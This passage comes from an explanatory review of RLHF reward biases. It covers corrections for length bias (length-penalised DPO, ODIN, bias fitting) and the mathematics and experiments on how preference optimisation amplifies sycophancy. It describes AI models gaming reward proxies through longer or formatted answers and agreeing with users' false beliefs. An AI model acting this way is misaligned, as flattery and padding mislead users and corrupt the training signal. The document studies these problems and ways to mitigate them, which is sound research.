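maximise E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x))

The ideal model now gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp((r − α|y|)/β), rescaled as before. Solving this for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt

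The last term cancels, as it does in ordinary DPO. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ(β · log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β · log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) + α(|w| − |l|))

The length penalty has a plus sign because it accounts for part of the vote in advance, so the model learns less from votes for longer answers than from votes for shorter ones. At the start of training, the two logarithms are zero and the prediction depends only on the length term. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 40 tokens longer, the predicted probability that it wins is 60%. The update is proportional to the remaining 40%, rather than the usual 50%, so it is 80% of its usual size. If the preferred answer is 40 tokens shorter, the predicted probability is 40% and the update is 120% of its usual size.

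Park and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters and two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of only 5%. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's.

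GPT-4 then compared the new answers with the ones people had preferred. At the same β, the length term slightly raised the win rate on dialogues and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Among models that wrote answers of the same length, it improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. Ordinary DPO can keep answers short only with a high β, which limits every kind of change. With the length term, the researchers could lower β and let the model learn more from the votes while keeping its answers as short.

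### Splitting the reward in two

A fixed price has to come from somewhere, and the developer usually finds it by trial and error. ODIN, a design for reward models from 2024, instead learns the effect of length along with everything else. The reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and their sum has to predict the votes:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + r_L(x, y)

Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss on this sum, plus

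λ · (|ρ(r_Q, |y|)| − ρ(r_L, |y|))

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The first part pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero. The second rewards the length score for following length closely. The length output can then account for votes that went to an answer because it was long, and developers discard it before they train the chatbot. This is close to style control, with r_L in the role of γ and r_Q in the role of β.

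### Fitting the curve first

A fixed penalty per token assumes that each extra token raises the reward by the same amount, and a correlation detects mainly straight-line relationships. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the reward in their reward model rose with length almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A penalty based on a straight line would therefore be too large or too small at many lengths.

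Their method has three stages. First they train an ordinary reward model and let it pick up the bias. Then they train a small second model, f, that sees only an answer's length and predicts its reward:

r̂ = f(|y|), trained to maximise |ρ(r, r̂)|

Because f has no access to the text, it can learn only the part of the reward that length predicts, whatever the shape of the curve. In the last stage the researchers train the reward model again to minimise

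−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

The first term keeps the reward model in agreement with the votes, and the second makes its scores independent of the fitted curve. The curve may change as the reward model changes, so training alternates between the two models every eight steps.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a length penalty and with ODIN, using Anthropic's dialogues and two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They replaced the human labels on 8,000 pairs of answers with each reward model's choices and trained chatbots on the results with DPO. The win rates below are against the SFT model, with GPT-4 as the judge and AlpacaEval's length control:

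| Correction | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: tokens | Gemma: win rate | Gemma: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 254 | 57.4% | 267 |
| Length penalty | 57.7% | 227 | 57.8% | 250 |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 244 | 58.0% | 214 |
| Bias fitting | 62.2% | 174 | 59.5% | 189 |

All three corrections shortened the answers. The penalty and ODIN changed judged quality by less than one percentage point, which is too little to interpret. Bias fitting cut length by about 30% and raised the win rate by 2 to 4 points. It also had the highest win rate with both base models in a best-of-8 test, although ODIN selected shorter answers for Qwen (115 tokens, compared with 125 for bias fitting). On IFEval, which tests whether a chatbot follows explicit instructions, the two chatbots trained with bias fitting improved from 17.4% to 19.0% and from 18.0% to 19.6%.

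The method's own developers produced these results, using short dialogues and one judge. The flattening at 100 tokens in particular may not hold for chatbots whose answers are usually several times as long.

Bias fitting lowered the Qwen reward model's agreement with people who had chosen the longer answer from 80.7% to 73.6%, and raised its agreement with those who had chosen the shorter one from 56.9% to 65.7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost 7 points came from a shortcut, since a reward model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the first group. But some of those longer answers may have won because they were more complete, and the accuracy figures can't separate them from answers that won because of their length.

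### When a correction goes too far

In the earlier example, 60% of raters choose an answer that is 200 words longer, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. If 0.2 of this comes from useful detail and 0.21 from a preference for length, a correction that removes everything associated with length subtracts the full 0.41. This still discourages padding, because 200 empty words would gain 0.21 and lose 0.41. But the thorough answer now gets no more reward than the short one, although its content is worth 0.2 more.

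Preference optimisation enlarges this error, as it does others. Suppose the reference model writes the two answers equally often and β is 0.1. The ideal chatbot would write the thorough answer 88% of the time under a reward that counted only content, but only 50% of the time under the corrected reward.

ODIN and bias fitting both carry this risk because they are designed to remove any relationship between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the wrong goal. People often prefer detailed explanations with supporting evidence, and some prompts explicitly request a long answer. A developer can reduce a length penalty, but can't tell from the preference data how much to reduce it.

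One remedy is to vary the correction by prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe a method called ALBM that analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly, so the penalty for length can differ between a request for a definition and a request for a detailed comparison. This works only if the analysis correctly judges how much the user wants to read.

There is some evidence of overshoot in practice. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested may be an example, but the padding in that test added nothing useful, so it doesn't show whether those models also mark down helpful detail. The loss of factual accuracy under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty is more directly relevant to that question.

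Formatting raises a similar question about what should count as bias. A numbered list helps someone following a recipe, and many people enjoy a chatbot with some character. In the Manning edition of his book, Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information and has value of its own. He notes that people commonly attribute the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 to its more entertaining personality, which he considers a real benefit to users. On this view, style control only estimates which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike, and the ordinary ranking is the better guide to which one they will enjoy using.

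### When another cue takes over

Even after a correction for length, a model can also earn reward through other superficial features. In Arena's regression, lists seemed far more important when length wasn't included, which shows how easily one feature can act as a proxy for another. A reward model that can't use length may likewise rely more on features that often accompany it, such as lists, headings or a confident manner.

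The overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed under their penalty is one such shift. The chatbot could still sound sure of itself in fewer words, so a developer who checked only the length of its answers would have judged the correction a success.

Formatting earned very little reward in Arena's votes once length was accounted for. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all close to zero in the full regression. But even a slight preference for formatting can decide which answer wins, as a slight preference for length can. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a significant bias. A developer could therefore remove length bias but introduce a bias toward bold text through a few hundred careless labels in a set of 50,000.

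*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites research in which training on superficial style weakened a model's safety guardrails because format took priority over harmlessness.

Adding more features to the correction helps only with cues that someone has thought of. Another approach is to ask judges for several ratings instead of one. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. It then had them compare answers separately on each quality, with a separate ranking for each, so that fluent writing could not make up for a false claim. This significantly improved language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy. Crowd workers' evaluations did not improve significantly, perhaps because raters can't mark down errors they don't notice.

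## How optimisation amplifies agreement with the user

Like length and formatting, agreement with the user can earn reward whether or not it improves an answer. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this makes a trained model more sycophantic. It depends on whether the answers that agree with the user also earn the most reward.

### When training raises agreement

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. Some of the starting model's answers agree with this false belief, and the rest correct it. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the belief. The average of A is then the model's rate of agreement.

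As before, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales. Here it is easier to write k for 1/β, so that a larger k means stronger optimisation. Each answer has the weight exp(kr), and the rescaling divides by Z, the average weight of the starting model's answers. The new rate of agreement is

E[A · exp(kr)] / Z

Subtracting the old rate, E[A], gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(kr)) / Z

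Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Z is always positive, so training raises agreement exactly when, among the starting model's answers, those that agree more with the user tend to have a larger exp(kr). This holds at any strength of optimisation, whatever the reason for the reward model's scores.

When every answer either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes

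change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections.

Suppose every correction has a reward of 0 and every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. At k = 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e, about 2.72, and a correction has a weight of 1. For a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time, agreement now counts for 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, against 0.7 for correction. The new rate is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.7), or 54%. The same calculation gives these rates for other starting points and strengths:

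| Agreement before training | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |

The model that starts at 2% gains only 3 percentage points at k = 1, while the model that starts at 30% gains 24. The factor p(1 − p) accounts for most of this difference, because it is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user. Fairly weak optimisation therefore has little effect on such a model, but at k = 5 even the 2% model usually agrees. The starting rate has to be measured on prompts in which the user states the false belief, because a model may answer a neutral question correctly every time and still agree with the user in 30% of its answers once the user has stated that belief.

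For weak optimisation there is a simpler rule. When k is small, exp(kr) is close to 1 + kr, and the change is approximately

k · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

At k = 0.1, the 30% model gains 0.1 × 0.21 × 1, or about 2 percentage points. The full formula gives almost exactly the same result. So under weak optimisation, a developer can predict the direction of the change by comparing two average rewards.

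### Rare answers with high rewards

Average rewards can mislead when optimisation is strong, because exp(kr) grows so quickly with r. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the rest, perhaps the most charming, have a reward of 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2, so the simple rule predicts that agreement will fall.

At k = 1, agreement falls from 30% to 21%. But at k = 3, an agreeing answer with a reward of 2 has a weight of about 403, compared with 20 for a correction, and agreement rises to 47%. A developer who checked only a lightly trained version of this model would conclude that training had made it less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which agreement rises under weak optimisation and falls under strong optimisation because a few corrections have very high rewards.

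Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, except that it uses only the order of the rewards. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change in agreement is

N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

For N = 16, U^(N−1) is about 0.2 for an answer at the 90th percentile (0.9^15) and about 0.00003 for one in the middle of the ranking. Only answers near the top have a real chance of selection, so the chance that the selected answer agrees with the user depends on how many of those top answers agree.

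In the first example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the user gets an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N answers agrees. With N = 4, this happens 76% of the time for the 30% model and 8% of the time for the 2% model. With N = 16, the figures rise to over 99% for the 30% model and 28% for the 2% model.

### How votes create the reward gap

So far the rewards have been fixed. In RLHF they come from people's comparisons, and the comparisons that matter here are those between one agreeing answer and one correction, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. They measure the raters' bias on a prompt by taking the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, then averaging:

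B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the share of raters who would choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and there is enough data, the learned rewards reproduce the log-odds of P. B then equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. The gap of 1 in the first example corresponds to about 73% of raters choosing the agreeing answer in every mixed pair. If 60% chose it, the gap would be 0.41, and the model that starts at 30% would reach 39% at k = 1 and 96% at k = 10.

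This bias is a preference for whatever the user believes. Raters might favour agreement both when one user claims that a diet works and when another claims that it doesn't, so a developer can't remove the bias just by including equal numbers of prompts from each side.

It might seem enough to check whether most raters prefer agreement, but B can be negative even when they do. Suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction in nine out of ten mixed pairs. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so absurd that only 1% choose it. Overall, agreement wins 54% of the votes. But the log-odds are +0.41 in the common pairs and −4.6 in the rare ones, so the average is

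0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ −0.09

Light training on these votes would slightly reduce agreement. The few crushing defeats count for more than the many narrow wins.

Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however large the majority for agreement, but in practice it is plausible only when the majority is small. If 95% of the agreeing answers won 95% of their votes, B would be negative only if the remaining 5% lost by odds of more than a trillion trillion to one. A large majority for agreement is therefore a good, though not conclusive, warning sign.

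Real votes also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. For example, raters may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The researchers construct a case with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the learned rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also show how large B has to be to rule this out. The reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all of the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the second term is 0.22. A B of 0.41 is then enough to guarantee that the rewards favour agreement. With an average error of 4 points the term is 0.44, and the guarantee is lost.

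### Testing public reward models

The mathematics shows what follows from a reward gap. To find out how often real reward models have one, Shapira and colleagues used SycophancyEval, a public set of factual questions with a user's opinion added. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says they are not sure. In others, the user responds to the chatbot's answer by saying it doesn't seem right and asking whether the chatbot is sure.

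For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers. They instructed the model to support the user's position in 64, and to put factual accuracy first and correct any mistake in the other 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The reward models' developers had trained them on human comparisons rather than the judgements of other models.

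The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and across the sets of questions, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The largest reward model scored agreement higher no less often than the smallest. But on most prompts the correcting answers had the higher average reward, so these models did not generally score agreement higher.

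The researchers next tested whether these gaps predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by whether the average reward favoured agreement or correction. They then ran best-of-N sampling on answers from a different chatbot, trained with SFT but not RLHF, and selected the answers with the same reward model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

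They also compared this chatbot with a public version trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, a widely used algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts. This can happen even if rewards favour correction on most prompts, because the size of each gap matters as well as its direction. Suppose the gap is 1 in favour of agreement on 35% of prompts and 0.5 in favour of correction on the rest. A model that starts at 30% agreement on every prompt would rise to about 32% overall at k = 1. The comparison covered only one pair of existing models, so it is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test, in which the researchers controlled the optimisation themselves.

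The figure of 30% to 40% may partly reflect style. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have been more encouraging or assertive. They did not control for length or positive tone. Such differences can have a large effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. If the corrections in the sycophancy test were more cautious than the agreeing answers, that caution could explain some of the measured gap.

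Some of the prompts are also poor examples of false belief. One asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so a reward model that prefers the answer "blue" is not rewarding a dangerous misconception.

The best-of-N result is less open to these objections, since it shows that the gap had the predicted effect regardless of its cause. But it tests only half the theory, because the experiment starts with finished reward models and doesn't measure the votes used to train them. The link from biased raters to biased rewards therefore depends on the proofs, which assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. No real developer has either.

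### A penalty for agreement

If a reward gap causes the increase, subtracting something from the reward for agreement should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would do this. Among all models that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does, they chose the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. They proved that RLHF produces exactly this model if developers replace the reward with

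corrected reward = r − λA

on prompts that express a false belief, and leave it alone on all others.

To find λ, note that the penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−kλ). The new rate of agreement is therefore

p · exp(−kλ) · m₁ / (p · exp(−kλ) · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

This equals the old rate, p, when the average weights of the two groups are the same, which means that exp(−kλ) · m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

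λ = (1/k) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative, because training then doesn't raise agreement in the first place.

In the first worked example, m₁ is exp(k) and m₀ is 1, so λ is 1 at every strength. The penalty lowers the reward for agreeing from 1 to 0, the same as for correcting, so the model's rate of agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54% or 76%. A penalty of 0.5 would let it rise to 41% at k = 1. In the example where a few agreeing answers are very charming, the penalty is zero at k = 1, where agreement falls anyway, and 0.24 at k = 3.

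The correction is the smallest possible because it changes only the balance between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. If one agreeing answer was twice as likely as another after ordinary RLHF, it still is, and the same holds among answers that correct the user. The model therefore keeps what it has learned about clarity, detail and tone within each group. But the correction only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training still does afterwards. A developer who wanted a lower rate would need a larger penalty. At k = 1, a penalty of 2 would reduce it to 14%.

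Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. A second version therefore uses a single λ for all prompts that express a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

A penalty for agreement is harder to apply than the length penalty described earlier, because a program can count tokens exactly but the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement. The detector might be an LLM judge or a smaller trained model, but either could miss agreement because users often imply their opinions and an answer can endorse a view through which facts it includes. Training would also reward the model for agreeing in ways the detector missed. For example, the model could learn to leave out objections instead of writing "you're right".

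The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would discourage the chatbot from confirming a user's correct answer. Fein and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed the "agreement" direction from their reward models. A developer can check a user's belief about a trivia question against an answer key, but there is no key for a business plan or a quarrel with a friend.

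Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so it is unclear whether it would preserve the benefits of RLHF in practice. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward that includes an agreement penalty, along with terms that reward the model for holding its position under pressure and for following the evidence it has been given. The training method, GRPO, scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If all the answers are equally sycophantic, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount and the model learns almost nothing from it, so the penalty can work only if the model sometimes produces a less sycophantic answer.

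### An earlier test on poems

There had already been an experiment with a similar penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They trained the probe on about 400 examples to recognise sycophantic answers from the internal state of a reward model. The examples included cases in which the user was right, so that the probe would not treat all agreement as sycophancy. They then subtracted the probe's score, S, from the reward:

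corrected reward = r − λS

They set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward itself among answers to the same prompt.

In the test, a chatbot, OpenChat-3.5, gave feedback on each poem three times: with no opinion from the user, after the user had said they really liked it, and after the user had said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each opinion had made the feedback more positive than the neutral version. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when they disliked it. For one model in the study, Starling-LM, the figures were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points. A chatbot that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap of about zero.

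Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers on 300 poems. When they selected answers with UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, the gap widened as N increased. When they subtracted the probe's score from the reward, the gap narrowed. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the gap narrowed even without this penalty, and narrowed further with it. One possible reason is that Starling-RM's training data came entirely from other models, while UltraRM's included human preferences. The researchers also suggest that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. Its behaviour fits the theory that stronger optimisation can increase or reduce agreement, depending on the reward.

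These results show that a penalty of this kind can reduce sycophancy, but they don't directly test the correction that Shapira and colleagues derived. The probe gave each answer a graded score instead of a simple verdict, and the penalty applied to every answer. Poems have no correct answer, so the test measured how far the feedback followed the user's taste rather than how often it endorsed a false belief. Some of the probe's training examples were feedback on other poems, so the test was easier than an unfamiliar task would have been.

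Best-of-N sampling can pick an answer that the probe scores too favourably only if the chatbot happens to write one, whereas reinforcement learning can make such answers more common over thousands of updates. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they leave the penalty's effect on general answer quality to future research.

### When people rate answers to their own prompts

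A penalty adjusts the reward after raters have biased it. To prevent the bias, a developer would need to know why raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even if they know the user is wrong, or that they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own belief.

If the second reason is important, the choice of rater should matter. The researchers conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic rewards and chatbots when people rate answers to their own prompts than when someone else rates them. A person who has just stated a false belief presumably holds it, while an independent rater may not.

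Who rates the answers could make a large difference. Suppose 20% of people hold a certain misconception, and everyone chooses the answer that matches their own belief 80% of the time. If the users who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own questions, 80% choose agreement, and the reward gap is +1.39. If independent raters judge those answers instead, only 32% choose agreement (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), and the gap is −0.75. At k = 1, a model that initially agrees 30% of the time would rise to 63% with the first group of raters and fall to 17% with the second. Independent raters would help much less with a misconception that nearly everyone holds. They also wouldn't help much if raters chose agreement mainly because it seemed kinder, since a stranger can also prefer the gentler answer.

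ChatGPT's users and Arena's visitors rate answers to their own prompts, while InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's. Existing datasets offer only indirect evidence about the conjecture. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger preference for agreeable answers in Arena's votes than in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, but the two also differ in their prompts and rating tasks. In a direct test, the person who wrote each prompt and an independent rater would judge the same pair of answers, and researchers would train a separate reward model on each set of votes.

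## Whether preference data is the source of sycophancy

The mathematics of amplification starts from a difference in reward between agreeing with a false belief and correcting it. It doesn't show how often real judgements create that difference, or how sycophantic a chatbot would be without those judgements. Researchers have most often named preference data as the main source of sycophancy, because raters seemed to like agreement. Three studies from 2026 cast doubt on or complicate that explanation. They covered different training stages, data and kinds of agreement, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

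### The case against the raters

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models short biographies in which invented users stated an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a two-choice question on the same topic. In one example, a researcher says he disagrees with a criticism of his field, then asks whether the model agrees with it. Larger models gave the user's view more often. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on the philosophy and research questions.

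The reward models in that study also scored the matching answers higher, which seemed to show that preference training contributed to sycophancy. But models with no preference training were about as sycophantic as the others, so the early evidence suggested that raters were only part of the explanation.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, made the fuller case that preference data is a source of sycophancy. The researchers found sycophancy in five commercial assistants, then examined about 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF) to see which features raters preferred. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on features such as truthfulness, friendliness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression, like the one Arena uses for style control, then estimated how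 strongly each feature predicted the raters' choices.

Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer people voted for. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

The regression holds the other listed features constant, so friendliness alone can't explain the result. However, "matches the user's beliefs" covers true beliefs as well as false ones, so the regression can't distinguish raters who reward flattery from raters who rightly reward an answer for confirming something the user got right.

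Myra Cheng and colleagues extended the argument to social sycophancy with the ELEPHANT benchmark, which uses requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model checks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the situation. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers in four preference datasets had significantly higher rates of social sycophancy than rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who summarise this result, note that the differences were small.

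Even a large difference would not show that raters made a finished chatbot sycophantic, since the model might have been just as sycophantic before it was trained on their preferences. Researchers need to compare copies of the same model from before and after preference training, and most companies don't release these.

### Testing models before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three model families whose developers do release them: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each family after every stage of training on three measures:

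- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine. Another model then writes rebuttals in favour of a particular wrong answer, some of them with invented citations. The score is the share of cases in which a correct answer became incorrect.
- The opinion test uses the biographies from Perez and colleagues. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- The ELEPHANT score is the average of four rates of validation, indirectness and accepted framing.

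| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
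| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine cases, the SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

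The effects of the earlier stages varied by benchmark. On ELEPHANT, SFT produced most of the increase in sycophancy. Olmo 3, for example, validated the user's feelings in 26% of its answers to advice questions before SFT and 84% afterwards, compared with 19% for answers written by people. On SycEval, the base models gave in to users most often, and SFT made them do so less often. Base models also produce many malformed answers. Only 15% to 48% of their ELEPHANT answers remained after Yang and colleagues filtered these out, so the first column of the table is less reliable than the others.

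One of the largest increases in sycophancy came after preference training, when Olmo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points in the final round of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.2 points during DPO. A developer who looked for sycophancy only in the preference data would have missed most of this rise.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training on Tülu 3. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50% on the opinion test, so only the part of the score above 50% measures sycophancy. For Tülu 3, that part grew from 34.8 to 42.0 points during preference training, an increase of about a fifth.

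ELEPHANT's averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the Reddit posts, which the forum had judged to describe bad behaviour, DPO made Olmo 3 validate the poster's feelings more often (88%, up from 74%) and avoid direct guidance more often (84%, up from 66%). But it also made the model accept the poster's framing less often (71%, down from 88%). Preference training seems to have made this model both gentler and more willing to question the poster's account. Whether that counts as more sycophantic depends on which of these changes matters most to the person reading the answer.

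### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to identify which training data encouraged the behaviour. They took 450 of the biographies and recorded a model's internal state when it gave the answer that agreed with the user, and again when it gave the other answer. The average difference is a direction inside the model, v, much like the length direction that Fein and colleagues removed from reward models. Each training example then gets the score

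s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

where a(x) is the model's average internal state as it reads the example, μ is the average over all the training data, and v has length one. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than the average example does.

Preference data scored higher for sycophancy than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data in Olmo 3, lower in Tülu 3, and about the same in SmolLM3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy in total than preference training does.

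This part of the study is much weaker than the tests of behaviour. The highest-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 consists of mathematics problems about invented people. A typical problem is to calculate how much Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his three children to the pool, which involves no opinion to agree with. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data tends to contain named individuals and words such as "pleased" and "glad". The direction may therefore respond to cheerful or personal text as well as to sycophancy.

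Counting examples also ignores that models learn differently from imitation and comparison. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones. A small dataset in which this difference is consistent could therefore have a larger effect than its size suggests.

### Whose preferences these models learned

Despite its title, *Don't Blame The Preferences* doesn't show that human raters are blameless, because these three models learned from other models' judgements. Olmo 3's preference pairs relied on GPT-4.1 or on the relative size of two models, and a GPT model judged the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. Yang and colleagues list the Tülu 3 mixture as the source of SmolLM3's preference data, so the three families aren't three independent tests.

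Human preferences could also have entered these models through the SFT data. Companies' leading chatbots wrote a sizeable share of the SFT answers, after going through preference training themselves. By imitating those answers, a new model could pick up a habit that human raters had once encouraged, and the habit would appear to originate in SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this, because the companies don't fully disclose their training methods. As a first check, they scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which records votes on Reddit answers. It scored below both the SFT and the preference data, but that result depends on the same doubtful direction.

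The study therefore can't show what happens in a product trained on its users' clicks. None of the three models was trained on people's ratings of answers to their own questions, either once or over repeated rounds. The models were also sycophantic before preference training, which left limited room for an increase. A company with a less sycophantic SFT model might see a larger effect, according to the amplification formula.

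The study does show that a model can become highly sycophantic without direct training on human votes. Removing bias from the votes wouldn't make such a model honest, because preference training would start from an SFT model that already agrees too much.

### How agreeable the preferred answers are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human votes directly and distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement, which Sharma's regression had not done. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each user claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported and so on, and scored each answer on a seven-point scale from 0 (a strong challenge to the claim) to 6 (explicit validation). The researchers then calculated a margin for each dataset, which was the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

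| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreeable answers weak, and it is weak on a typical pair. But pairs that tie on agreeableness do little to change how much a model agrees during training, so the pairs that differ matter more. In those pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A 59% preference is about as strong as the length preferences that made answers much longer in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, so it could matter if training turns it into reward.

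Whether it produces sycophancy depends on which claims the raters were rewarding. The margins vary greatly with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
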